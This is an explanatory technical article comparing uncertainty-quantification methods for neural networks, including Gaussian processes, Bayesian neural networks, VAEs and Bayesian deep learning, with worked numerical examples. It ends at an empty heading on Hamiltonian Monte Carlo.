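# Uncertainty quantification for neural networks: Gaussian processes, Bayesian neural networks, variational autoencoders and Bayesian deep learning compared

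## Uncertainty in a neural network's predictions and how it is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs roughly match a set of examples. The trained network can then make predictions from new inputs, such as a diagnosis from a scan or a price for a house. Uncertainty quantification attaches to each prediction a measure of how far it may be wrong. Doctors and engineers need this measure to decide when to overrule a network, and researchers use it to choose which data to collect next. Most methods take the measure from Bayesian statistics, which uses a probability distribution to represent whatever remains unknown. Gaussian processes, Bayesian neural networks, variational autoencoders and the looser practice of Bayesian deep learning differ first in which unknown quantities the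 distribution describes.

### Why one output probability is not enough

An ordinary classifier already outputs probabilities. Its last layer computes one score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}}.$$

A classifier's probabilities must sum to one across the classes in its training set, which leaves no probability for "none of these". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has some feature that separates dogs from cats, the network may label it "dog" with high confidence. A probability of 0.98 for "dog" means that "dog" fits much better than "cat". It doesn't show whether the training pictures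 included anything like this one, because the network didn't need that information to tell cats from dogs.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that overconfidence far from the data occurs in ReLU networks, a very common kind. A ReLU network is built from units that pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, so it divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is a linear function plus a constant within each. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger number, it eventually stays in a single region, where every logit changes linearly and the gaps between logits grow without limit. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. Under a mild condition on the weights, the confidence tends to 1 for almost every starting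 input. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a popular correction for overconfidence, does not help, since the gaps still grow. The paper also proves that radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points, do not have this problem. Far from the data every bump shrinks towards zero, and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability near $1/K$. Overconfidence far from the data therefore depends on the classifier's architecture.

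The theorem's practical importance is less clear, because it requires unbounded inputs and pixel values are bounded, as Hein and colleagues point out. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) also argues that hugely magnified inputs are an unusual kind of unfamiliar input, so low-dimensional pictures of the failure are a poor guide to deep networks on complex tasks. This objection to the geometry is fair, but the single probability still separates familiar from unfamiliar images poorly. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. When they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed as familiar, on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed as well.

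### Noise and ignorance

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare guessing whether a coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but can resolve only the uncertainty about the word by looking it up in a dictionary.

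Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data does not remove it under the chosen model. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model or parameters, and more data can reduce it. The most-cited version of these definitions in deep learning is from Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). They also observed that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data.

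The kind of uncertainty matters when someone can wait, hand the case to a human, or pay for more data, though it may not matter to someone who must place a single bet immediately. Labelling another thousand examples is a good investment if the network has had too few, but a waste of money if the labels are pure noise.

The definition includes the words "under the chosen model" because what looks like noise can be missing information. Two classes may overlap when a data set records one measurement per object but separate cleanly once it records a second. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, make the same point with a die, whose roll is random only for a model that ignores the microscopic details. They add that in standard quantum mechanics, some randomness remains under any model. Critics have also challenged the terms themselves. Young (2026), in *Epistemic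 Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that the definition based on reducibility can contradict the usual measure, and Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found several conflicting meanings in use.

Haußmann and colleagues list several sources of epistemic uncertainty: too little data, accidents of training such as the random starting weights, a class of models that does not contain the truth, and use of the model outside the conditions it was trained for. A probability distribution over the weights of one architecture directly represents uncertainty from limited data, but it does not help if no setting of those weights could be right.

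### Prior, posterior and the averaged prediction

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a probability distribution $p(w)$ over the unknown quantities $w$ before any data arrive. For a network these are usually the weights. The data $D$ then favour the settings that predicted them well, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution over the unknowns after the data have been taken into account:

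$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

The denominator is the probability of the data averaged over every possible setting of the weights. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a neural network, as Kendall and Gal explain. Much of the field consists of methods that avoid having to compute it exactly.

To predict the outcome $y_*$ for a new input $x_*$, a Bayesian does not pick the best $w$. The prediction is an average over all of them, each weighted by its posterior probability:

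$$p(y_*\mid x_*,D)=\int p(y_*\mid x_*,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution. In practice one draws a limited number of weight settings, say $M$, and averages their $M$ predictions.

Haußmann and colleagues use an example that can be solved exactly, a biased coin that gives a one with probability 0.35 and a zero otherwise. Their prior for that probability is the Beta(2, 2) distribution, which peaks gently at one half. After $N$ tosses with $k$ ones, the posterior is Beta(2 + $k$, 2 + $N$ − $k$). If ten tosses give three ones, the posterior has mean 0.357 and standard deviation 0.124. If 10,000 tosses give 3,500 ones, the mean is 0.350 and the standard deviation is 0.005. The additional tosses hardly change the forecast for the next toss, which is as unpredictable as before, but they remove almost all doubt about the coin's probability of giving a one.

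### Splitting the total

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out two ways to divide the uncertainty of a prediction into its aleatoric and epistemic parts. One uses variance and suits numerical predictions. It rests on the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_*\mid x_*,D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y_*\mid x_*,w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{w}\big(\mathbb{E}[y_*\mid x_*,w]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

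The aleatoric term is the average noise predicted by the models, and the epistemic term is the spread of their mean predictions.

If three models are equally probable under the posterior and predict means of 1, 2 and 3 for the same input, each with a variance of 0.5, the average noise is 0.5. The variance of the means around their average of 2 is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. The total variance is 1.17, and more than half of it is epistemic: disagreement between the models that further data might settle. The divisor is the number of models, as in the formula for sets of networks in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026). Some software divides by one less, which would make the epistemic part 1. For the coin, the same decomposition gives an epistemic part of 0.015 out of 0.230 after ten tosses, and about 0.00002 out of 0.228 after ten thousand.

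Variance makes little sense for class labels, which have no natural order or distance. Entropy takes its place. The entropy of a distribution, $H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$, measures its unpredictability in bits: zero for a certain outcome, one for a fair coin. The split reads

$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y_*\mid x_*,D)\big]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H[p(y_*\mid x_*,w)]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y_*;w\mid x_*,D)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

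The last term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much learning the true label would reveal on average about which weights are right.

Suppose one model gives two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and a second, equally probable model gives them (0.1, 0.9). The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic uncertainty. If both models had predicted (0.5, 0.5), the averaged prediction would have been the same but the epistemic uncertainty would have been zero, so a user cannot tell the two cases apart from the averaged probabilities alone.

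Mutual information and the variance split can also give different results. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes that mutual information depends on the full shape of each model's predictive distribution, while the variance split uses only means and variances. Suppose one model predicts −1 or +1 with equal probability and another always predicts 0. Both have a mean of 0, so the epistemic variance is zero. The mutual information is one bit, because a single observation would reveal which model is right.

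Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy split on small artificial problems, using the network's uncertainty to choose which points to label next. On a curve whose noise varied from place to place, choosing by epistemic uncertainty gave an average test log-likelihood (higher is better) of −1.79 after 150 rounds, against −1.92 for choosing by total uncertainty. On a curve with two branches, the results were nearly equal because total and epistemic uncertainty rose in the same places. The networks had two layers of 20 units, so the experiment illustrates the idea but gives little evidence about large networks.

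### Testing the numbers

No data set includes the true uncertainty of each example, so researchers test uncertainty estimates indirectly. Three tests are common in the literature.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. In the example of *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), of all the cases to which a model gives a probability of 0.3 for some label, 30% should turn out to have that label. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the main measure in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). One sorts the $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

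$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

If a network makes 60 predictions at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, and makes 40 at 0.6 and gets 24 right, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06. The result depends on the choice of bins. The 2017 paper found that the networks of its day were poorly calibrated, but by 2021 some families of image classifiers were both accurate and well calibrated. But good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts how a network behaves once the data change, as Gillis and Trappenberg stress.

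A perfectly calibrated forecast can still be useless. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish wet days from dry ones. The negative log-likelihood measures this difference as well as calibration. It is the average of $-\log p(y_i\mid x_i)$, where $p(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and lower is better. The 50% forecaster scores 0.69 in natural logarithms. One who announces 90% on half the days and 10% on the others, with rain occurring at those rates, is equally well calibrated and scores 0.33. The measure is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated distribution is the true one, so a model cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating or hiding uncertainty. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily,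 with a penalty of 4.6 for an outcome that was given a probability of 0.01.

The third test measures how well a model's uncertainty identifies out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike its training data. The tester mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs, uses the model's uncertainty as a score, and flags every input above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more familiar ones by mistake. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A score based on distance from the training data in the network's internal features had an AUROC of 0.537.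 AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so estimates that are all ten times too large get the same result as correct ones. The result also varies greatly with the unfamiliar inputs the tester picks.

### Four places for the distribution

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. *Building Bayesian Neural Networks with Blocks* (2018) describes its values at any finite set of inputs as jointly Gaussian. A kernel function determines how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated, and the prediction at each input has a mean and a variance. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a prior over its weights, and the posterior is approximated by sampling or by variational inference, which replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder network, which maps an input to a distribution over hidden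 codes (short lists of numbers), and a decoder network, which maps codes back to inputs. Bayesian deep learning (BDL) refers more broadly to approximate Bayesian methods for large networks, including dropout, which switches off random units, and deep ensembles, which average several networks trained from different random starts.

These names overlap. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2022) uses "Bayesian deep learning" (BDL) in the usual way, to cover sampling, variational inference, dropout and ensembles, so a BNN is one kind of BDL. A second usage reserves the term for networks joined to a graphical model. In this comparison, BNN refers to methods that work directly on the weight posterior, and BDL refers to substitutes that need less computation. A GP need not contain a network. It is non-parametric, and *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) points out that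 it has no model parameters, fixed or random.

A VAE's uncertainty is about something different from that of the other three methods, so comparing them requires some care. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes a classifier, which computes $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label given an input, from a VAE, which learns $P(x)$, the distribution of the inputs themselves. A VAE's codes describe an individual input, and its weights are normally single numbers, as in an ordinary network. A wide distribution over codes is therefore not evidence of uncertainty about a label.

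Five criteria serve for the comparison:

- Nonlinear mapping: a strong method fits complicated relations between inputs and outputs, including abrupt ones, without someone having to specify their form beforehand.
- Representation learning: it finds from the data the features in which the prediction becomes easy, such as edges and shapes in an image.
- Epistemic uncertainty: its estimate is large where the data leave the answer open, above all away from the training data, and shrinks as relevant data arrive.
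- Interpretability: a person can read from the fitted model what it assumes and why a given prediction is uncertain.
- Computational cost: training, storage and prediction stay affordable as the data grow, a hard demand for an exact GP, whose cost rises with the cube of the number of data points, as *Robust design optimization for a nonlinear system* (2026) notes, so that twice the data takes eight times the work.

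## Gaussian processes: exact inference over functions

To use a Gaussian process (GP), one specifies how smooth the unknown function is likely to be and how quickly it tends to vary. Given data, a formula turns these assumptions into a prediction with error bars at every input. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, call this a "principled, practical, probabilistic approach" to learning. It has other names in other fields, including kriging, a term that *Gaussian Process Regression* traces to geostatistics in the 1960s.

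The main argument for GPs is that inference is exact, whereas a neural network's posterior needs approximation and two training runs on the same data can give different predictions. A GP with fixed settings gives the same mean and variance to anyone who uses the same data and assumptions. If two people get different results on the same data, they can trace the difference to a stated assumption.

### The mean function and the kernel

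A mean function $m$ and a kernel $k$ together define a GP over functions $f$:

$$m(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x)],\qquad k(x,x')=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-m(x))(f(x')-m(x'))\big].$$

The mean function gives the expected value at each input before any data are observed, and most users set it to zero. The kernel $k$ gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. For inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the function values have a covariance matrix $K$ with entries $k(x_i,x_j)$. A formula can serve as a kernel only if $K$ never implies a negative variance for a weighted sum of function values.

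The most widely used kernel in machine learning is the squared exponential, also known as the Gaussian or RBF kernel:

$$k_{\mathrm{SE}}(r)=\sigma_f^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $r$ is the distance between two inputs and $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the function at any one input. The lengthscale $\ell$ is roughly how far the input must move before the function can change substantially. The correlation between function values is 0.61 at a distance of one lengthscale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. Rasmussen and Williams also note that, in one dimension, a function drawn from this prior crosses zero upward about once every $2\pi\ell$, or 6.3 lengthscales.

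Functions with a squared-exponential kernel are extremely smooth, with derivatives of every order. The statistician Michael Stein argued in 1999 that this is unrealistic for many physical processes and recommended the Matérn kernels, which have an extra parameter $\nu$ for roughness. Two of them are common in machine learning:

$$k_{3/2}(r)=\sigma_f^2\left(1+\frac{\sqrt3\,r}{\ell}\right)e^{-\sqrt3\,r/\ell},\qquad k_{5/2}(r)=\sigma_f^2\left(1+\frac{\sqrt5\,r}{\ell}+\frac{5r^2}{3\ell^2}\right)e^{-\sqrt5\,r/\ell}.$$

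A Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel is once differentiable when $\nu=3/2$ and twice differentiable when $\nu=5/2$. As $\nu$ approaches infinity, the kernel converges to the squared exponential.

Duvenaud writes in *The Kernel Cookbook* that the kernel determines almost everything about how a GP generalizes, which is why some GP software has no default kernel. Users can read assumptions such as smoothness from the kernel's formula, but they must also supply those assumptions themselves.

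### Computing the posterior

Suppose that each measurement is the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise, $y_i=f(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, and that the noise has variance $\sigma_n^2$. One could in principle draw a huge number of functions from the prior and keep those that agree with the data. Because everything is jointly Gaussian, the same result follows from a formula. In *Regression*, the second chapter of their textbook, Rasmussen and Williams derive the posterior mean and variance at a new input $x_*$ for a GP with a prior mean of zero:

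$$\bar f(x_*)=k_*^\top\,(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y,$$

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x_*)]=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^\top\,(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k_*.$$

The vector $k_*$ holds the covariances between the new input and the $n$ training inputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is the prior variance minus a term for the information the measurements provide about $f(x_*)$. Inverting the $n\times n$ matrix makes the computation for an exact GP grow as $n^3$, so large data sets need approximations.

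With one measurement, the matrix $K+\sigma_n^2I$ is a single number. For a squared-exponential kernel with variance 1 and lengthscale 1, a noise variance of 0.1, and the measurement $y=1$ at $x=0$, that number is 1.1. The posterior mean is then $k_*/1.1$ and the posterior variance is $1-k_*^2/1.1$.

| New input | Covariance with the measured point | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
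| $x=0$ | 1.000 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| $x=1$ | 0.607 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| $x=3$ | 0.011 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

At the measured point the variance drops from 1 to 0.09, staying above zero because the measurement was noisy. One lengthscale away, two thirds of the original variance remains, and at $x=3$ the variance is almost unchanged. These variances measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the function itself. The variance for predicting a new noisy measurement also includes the noise variance of 0.1, which is the aleatoric part.

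The squared-exponential and Matérn kernels fall towards zero as inputs move apart, so a GP that uses them becomes less certain away from the data and its prediction returns to the prior. A ReLU classifier, by contrast, can become more confident as an input moves away from the data. But the GP's variance rises only to the prior variance, an assumed value that is 1 here. If the function varies far more outside the measured region, the error bars there will be too narrow.

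The measured value $y$ appears in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. If the measurement in the example had been 100 instead of 1, the variances in the table would be the same. Roman Garnett's *Gaussian Processes*, a chapter of a textbook on Bayesian optimization, gives the standard deviation after one measurement as $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the prior standard deviation and $\rho$ is the correlation between the measurement and the function value. A surprising measurement therefore moves the mean further than an expected one but shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor.

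The posterior variance does not depend on the measured outputs, which can look absurd when measurements conflict. Two measurements at $x=0$ reduce the variance there to 0.048 whether both are 1 or one is 1 and the other is −1, even though a noise variance of 0.1 makes such a gap very unlikely. The outputs can affect the error bars only if they are used to fit the kernel or the noise level.

### Setting the lengthscale and the noise

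The lengthscale, the function variance and the noise variance are known as hyperparameters. Most users choose them by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all functions in the prior. For a GP with Gaussian noise it has a closed form:

$$\log p(y\mid X)=-\tfrac12\,y^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}y-\tfrac12\log\lvert K+\sigma_n^2I\rvert-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi.$$

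The first term measures how well the data fit the assumptions. The second penalizes flexibility, because the determinant is large when the prior spreads its probability over many possible data sets, leaving little for each one. The last term depends only on the number of measurements.

For the conflicting measurements of 1 and −1, raising the noise variance from 0.1 to 1 increases the log marginal likelihood from −11.1 to −3.4, because the fit improves by much more than the penalty grows. The posterior variance at $x=0$ rises from 0.048 to 0.33. For two measurements that agree, at 1 and 1, the same change lowers the log marginal likelihood from −1.5 to −2.7, so the smaller noise variance is better. The outputs therefore do influence the error bars, through the hyperparameters.

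Rasmussen and Williams show the same trade-off for the lengthscale. They generated data from a GP with lengthscale 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fitted models with the wrong lengthscale, choosing the other hyperparameters by marginal likelihood. With a lengthscale of 0.3, the fitted noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005. The fitted function bent sharply between two nearby points with different values, and its error bars widened rapidly away from the data. With a lengthscale of 3, the fitted noise standard deviation rose to 0.89, and the model replaced the real variation with a slowly varying curve and a lot of noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings than for either alternative.

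The procedure also did well on a harder problem in the same chapter, predicting the torque at one joint of a robot arm from 21 positions, velocities and accelerations. The GP, with a separate lengthscale for each input, had a mean squared error of 1.1% of the variance of the targets, compared with 4.0% for the best competing method, 7.5% for linear regression and 10.4% for a physical model of the arm. An exact GP on all 44,484 training examples would have needed too much computation, so this result came from an approximation built on 4,096 of them.

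Opinions differ on how far to trust the marginal likelihood. In the lecture *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (2022), Rasmussen teaches that it automatically prefers simple explanations and so avoids overfitting. Mohammed and Cawley, in *Over-Fitting in Model Selection with Gaussian Process Regression*, warn that one can overfit the marginal likelihood itself by tuning the hyperparameters to random features of the sample. The two positions are compatible because averaging over functions guards against overfitting by any one function, but choosing the single best set of hyperparameters does not average over them. The risk is greatest with few data and many lengthscales.

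### Where the exactness stops

The formulas require Gaussian noise, which class labels do not have. A GP classifier squeezes the function's values into the range 0 to 1 and treats the results as class probabilities. The posterior over functions is then no longer Gaussian and has no closed formula. *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification* (Kuss and Rasmussen, 2005) compared two Gaussian approximations to it. Laplace's method centres a Gaussian on the posterior's peak and matches its curvature there. Expectation propagation adjusts the Gaussian one data point at a time by matching means and variances. Expectation propagation performed better and came close to a sophisticated sampling method. *Non Gaussian Likelihoods*, a documentation page for the GP software library GPyTorch, instead recommends variational inference because it suits gradient-based software and large data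 sets. The uncertainty of a GP classifier, like that of a Bayesian neural network, therefore depends on the quality of an approximation.

Even in regression, the posterior is exact only for given hyperparameters. If a user picks the single best lengthscale, the error bars leave out uncertainty about the lengthscale. The search for that value may also end at different peaks of the marginal likelihood, so the result can depend on where the search starts, as it does in neural network training, though to a lesser degree.

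A poor fit can be hard to notice. Honegumi's *Frequentist Vs. Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Models*, a guide for experimenters, shows a GP fitted to a few points with a popular library's default settings. The prediction is a flat line whose error bars cover the spread of the data, which means the whole pattern has been fitted as noise. The problem is easy to see in a plot with one input, but a function of ten inputs can't be plotted this way.

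### What a wrong kernel does to the error bars

In the worked example, changing the lengthscale from 1 to 3 reduces the variance at $x=1$ from 0.67 to 0.19. If 1 was the right value, the new error bars are about half as wide as they should be, and the formula includes no check for this.

The kernel's smoothness can have a similar effect. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) argues that the squared-exponential kernel is a brittle default, because it treats information from one small region as information about the whole function and shrinks the variance everywhere. For example, with variance and lengthscale both 1, an exact measurement at $x=0$ leaves a variance of 0.63 at $x=1$ under the squared-exponential kernel and 0.73 under the Matérn kernel with $\nu=5/2$. Adding exact measurements at −0.5 and −1, which are further from $x=1$, cuts the variance there to 0.32 under the squared-exponential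 kernel, because such a smooth function must continue its trend, but only to 0.64 under the Matérn kernel. If the real function has a kink between 0 and 1, a variance of 0.32 is badly overconfident. Matérn kernels can also produce overconfidence, but the paper finds it much less severe.

A rougher kernel can still have poor coverage. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) compared kernels on a simulated system whose unknown part was quadratic. The Matérn kernel with $\nu=5/2$ had better coverage but larger prediction errors, and its nominal 95% intervals still contained only 74.5% of the test points. This was one small benchmark, but if an engineer had used those intervals as safety limits, the system would have been outside them about five times as often as planned.

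Defenders of GPs reply that the kernel is a hypothesis that users can test against data. A user can fit several kernels and keep the one with the highest marginal likelihood, or compare them by cross-validation, which scores predictions on data left out of the fit. Williams (2006) presents both criteria in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*.

A more cautious user averages over hyperparameters instead of choosing one set. One measurement gives no information about the lengthscale, so if lengthscales of 1 and 3 were equally probable beforehand, they remain so after observing $y=1$ at $x=0$. At $x=3$, the two models predict means of 0.01 and 0.55, with variances of 1.00 and 0.67. By the law of total variance, the averaged prediction has a variance of 0.906, of which 0.833 is the average of the two variances and 0.073 comes from the disagreement between the means. This is much larger than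 the 0.67 from a lengthscale of 3 alone. The contribution from the disagreement depends on the measured output, and would have been 0.659 if $y$ had been 3. However, the averaged prediction is no longer Gaussian, and computing the average over a continuous range of lengthscales usually requires sampling.

Both replies depend on at least one candidate kernel being adequate. *Kernel Model Validation* (Graziani and Ngom, 2025) proposes a formal test of that assumption. A GP predicts a batch of new measurements as one joint Gaussian distribution, so a correct kernel implies a definite pattern of errors, which the test compares with the real ones. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) replaces the ordinary posterior with one that targets the quality of the predictive distribution. On synthetic and real data with misspecified models, this version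 was better calibrated than standard GPs, but it requires sampling and so loses the closed formula that made GPs attractive.

### Expensive experiments with few data points

GPs remain the usual choice where each data point is expensive. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical materials science problem with 5 to 15 adjustable quantities, such as composition and temperature. Each experiment takes days to weeks and costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, so researchers can explore less than 0.1% of the possible designs.

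Bayesian optimization chooses experiments one at a time. A surrogate model, fitted to the results so far, predicts the outcome of each possible experiment and the uncertainty of that prediction. An acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a score. The laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score and adds the result to the model's data. Garnett calls GPs the "workhorse" of Bayesian approaches to such numerical tasks.

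One common score is the posterior mean plus a multiple of the posterior standard deviation. In the worked example, with a multiple of 2 and larger outputs preferred, the scores are 1.51 at $x=0$, 2.18 at $x=1$ and 2.01 at $x=3$. Repeating the measurement at $x=0$ would add little information, while $x=1$ has both a promising mean and considerable uncertainty. With a multiple of 3, the unexplored point $x=3$ scores highest, at 3.01 against 3.00 for $x=1$. Without usable error bars, the three inputs could be ranked only by their means, which would lead to measuring $x=0$ again.

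The small number of measurements suits a GP. The covariance matrix is small, so exact inference takes little compute, and a sensible kernel supplies information that a network would have to learn from examples. Refitting after each experiment is also quick compared with the days spent in the laboratory.

Hyperparameters are also hard to determine from few data, which matters in Bayesian optimization because the search uses the error bars to choose its next experiment. *Wasserstein Barycenter Gaussian Process based Bayesian Optimization* (2025) notes that hyperparameters set by maximum likelihood can leave the search stuck at a local optimum. Deliberately shortening the lengthscale encourages exploration but leads to more poor experiments. Li and Luo (2026) describe a feedback loop in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*. The search gathers its data in the region that looks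 best, and a locally wrong model can become overconfident in that same region. Their remedy raises the likelihood to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which gives the data less weight. With Gaussian noise, a power of one half is equivalent to doubling the noise variance, and in the worked example it would raise the variance at $x=0$ from 0.09 to 0.17. The method lowers $\alpha$ when prediction errors exceed the model's stated uncertainty and moves it back towards 1 as calibration improves.

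The experiment can also be a slow computer simulation. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, report that GPs are widely used as fast substitutes for slow physics codes. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, uses them similarly for economic models. Some of these models have up to 500 continuous variables, far more than a typical laboratory problem, but GPs can handle that many only with a method that first finds a few combinations of the variables that matter most.

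## Bayesian neural networks: a probability distribution over the weights

With a Gaussian process, the user has to supply a kernel. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) uses an ordinary network, which learns its own features, but replaces the single trained value of each weight with a probability distribution. Gillis and Trappenberg trace the approach to David MacKay, who published a practical version in 1992, and Radford Neal, who applied Monte Carlo sampling to networks in 1995. According to Wilson and Izmailov's *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), MacKay and Neal both generally favoured models that are as flexible as possible.

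Wilson and Izmailov argue for flexible models using the example of monthly airline passenger numbers, which one could fit with a straight line, a cubic or a polynomial of degree 10,000. They prefer the last, because it includes the other two as special cases and the true explanation is probably complicated. Most audiences reject it for fear of overfitting. The danger lies in relying on one set of coefficients, so a Bayesian chooses a prior that makes wildly varying curves improbable and averages over the posterior.

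Neural networks often have millions of weights and only thousands of training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the examples about equally well but give different predictions for new inputs. Ordinary training keeps only one setting, so it doesn't capture these differences. Averaging predictions over the plausible settings helps most in this situation, and would change almost nothing if the data fit only one setting well.

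### A network with one weight

The smallest possible example has a single weight $w$ and predicts $y=wx$ plus noise. Suppose that the prior on $w$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, that the noise also has variance 1, and that someone takes $n$ measurements $y_1,\dots,y_n$, all at $x=1$. The inverse of a variance is known as the precision. The prior contributes a precision of 1 and so does each measurement, which gives the posterior

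$$p(w\mid D)=\mathcal N\!\left(\frac{\sum_i y_i}{1+n},\ \frac{1}{1+n}\right).$$

The prediction at a new input $x$ multiplies $w$ by $x$, so its epistemic variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_w(wx)=\frac{x^2}{1+n}.$$

After four measurements, the epistemic variance is 0.2 at $x=1$ and 1.8 at $x=3$. After 99 measurements, these values fall to 0.01 and 0.09. The aleatoric variance stays at 1 throughout. Epistemic uncertainty therefore shrinks as data arrive and grows with distance from the origin. It has no upper limit, unlike the variance of a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel.

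Every line $y=wx$ passes through the origin, so the epistemic variance at $x=0$ is zero even with no data there. If the true relation does not pass through the origin, the error bars at $x=0$ are wrong, and more data at $x=1$ will not widen them.

### Why a real network has no such formula

Adding one hidden unit with a tanh activation, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, gives the network $f(x)=v\tanh(wx)$. The logarithm of the posterior now contains the terms $-\tfrac12(y_i-v\tanh(wx_i))^2$, which are not quadratic in $v$ and $w$, so the posterior is no longer Gaussian. The integral in the denominator of Bayes' rule also has no closed form. Computing it by brute force is infeasible for large networks, because trying ten values for each of a million weights would take $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ evaluations.

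The posterior also has several separate peaks, or modes. Since $\tanh(-a)=-\tanh(a)$, changing the signs of both $v$ and $w$ leaves the function unchanged. In a layer of $H$ tanh units, one can make this change for each unit independently, which gives $2^H$ equivalent settings, and can also put the units in any of $H!$ orders. Every generic setting therefore belongs to a group of

$$2^H\times H!$$

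settings that make identical predictions. For $H=3$ there are 8 × 6 = 48, and for $H=50$ about $3\times10^{79}$. Under a zero-mean Gaussian prior with the same variance for every unit, all of them are equally probable.

These copies are why a BNN averages predictions instead of weights. In the network $v\tanh(wx)$, the pairs $(v,w)$ and $(-v,-w)$ are equally plausible, so the posterior mean of each weight is zero. A network with those mean weights predicts zero everywhere, even when the individual pairs fit the data well.

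Missing modes does harm only when they correspond to different functions, because copies of the same function add nothing to the average. Wilson and Izmailov argue that a sample from a new mode improves the average much more than another sample from the same mode, since predictions vary little within a mode.

### Sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

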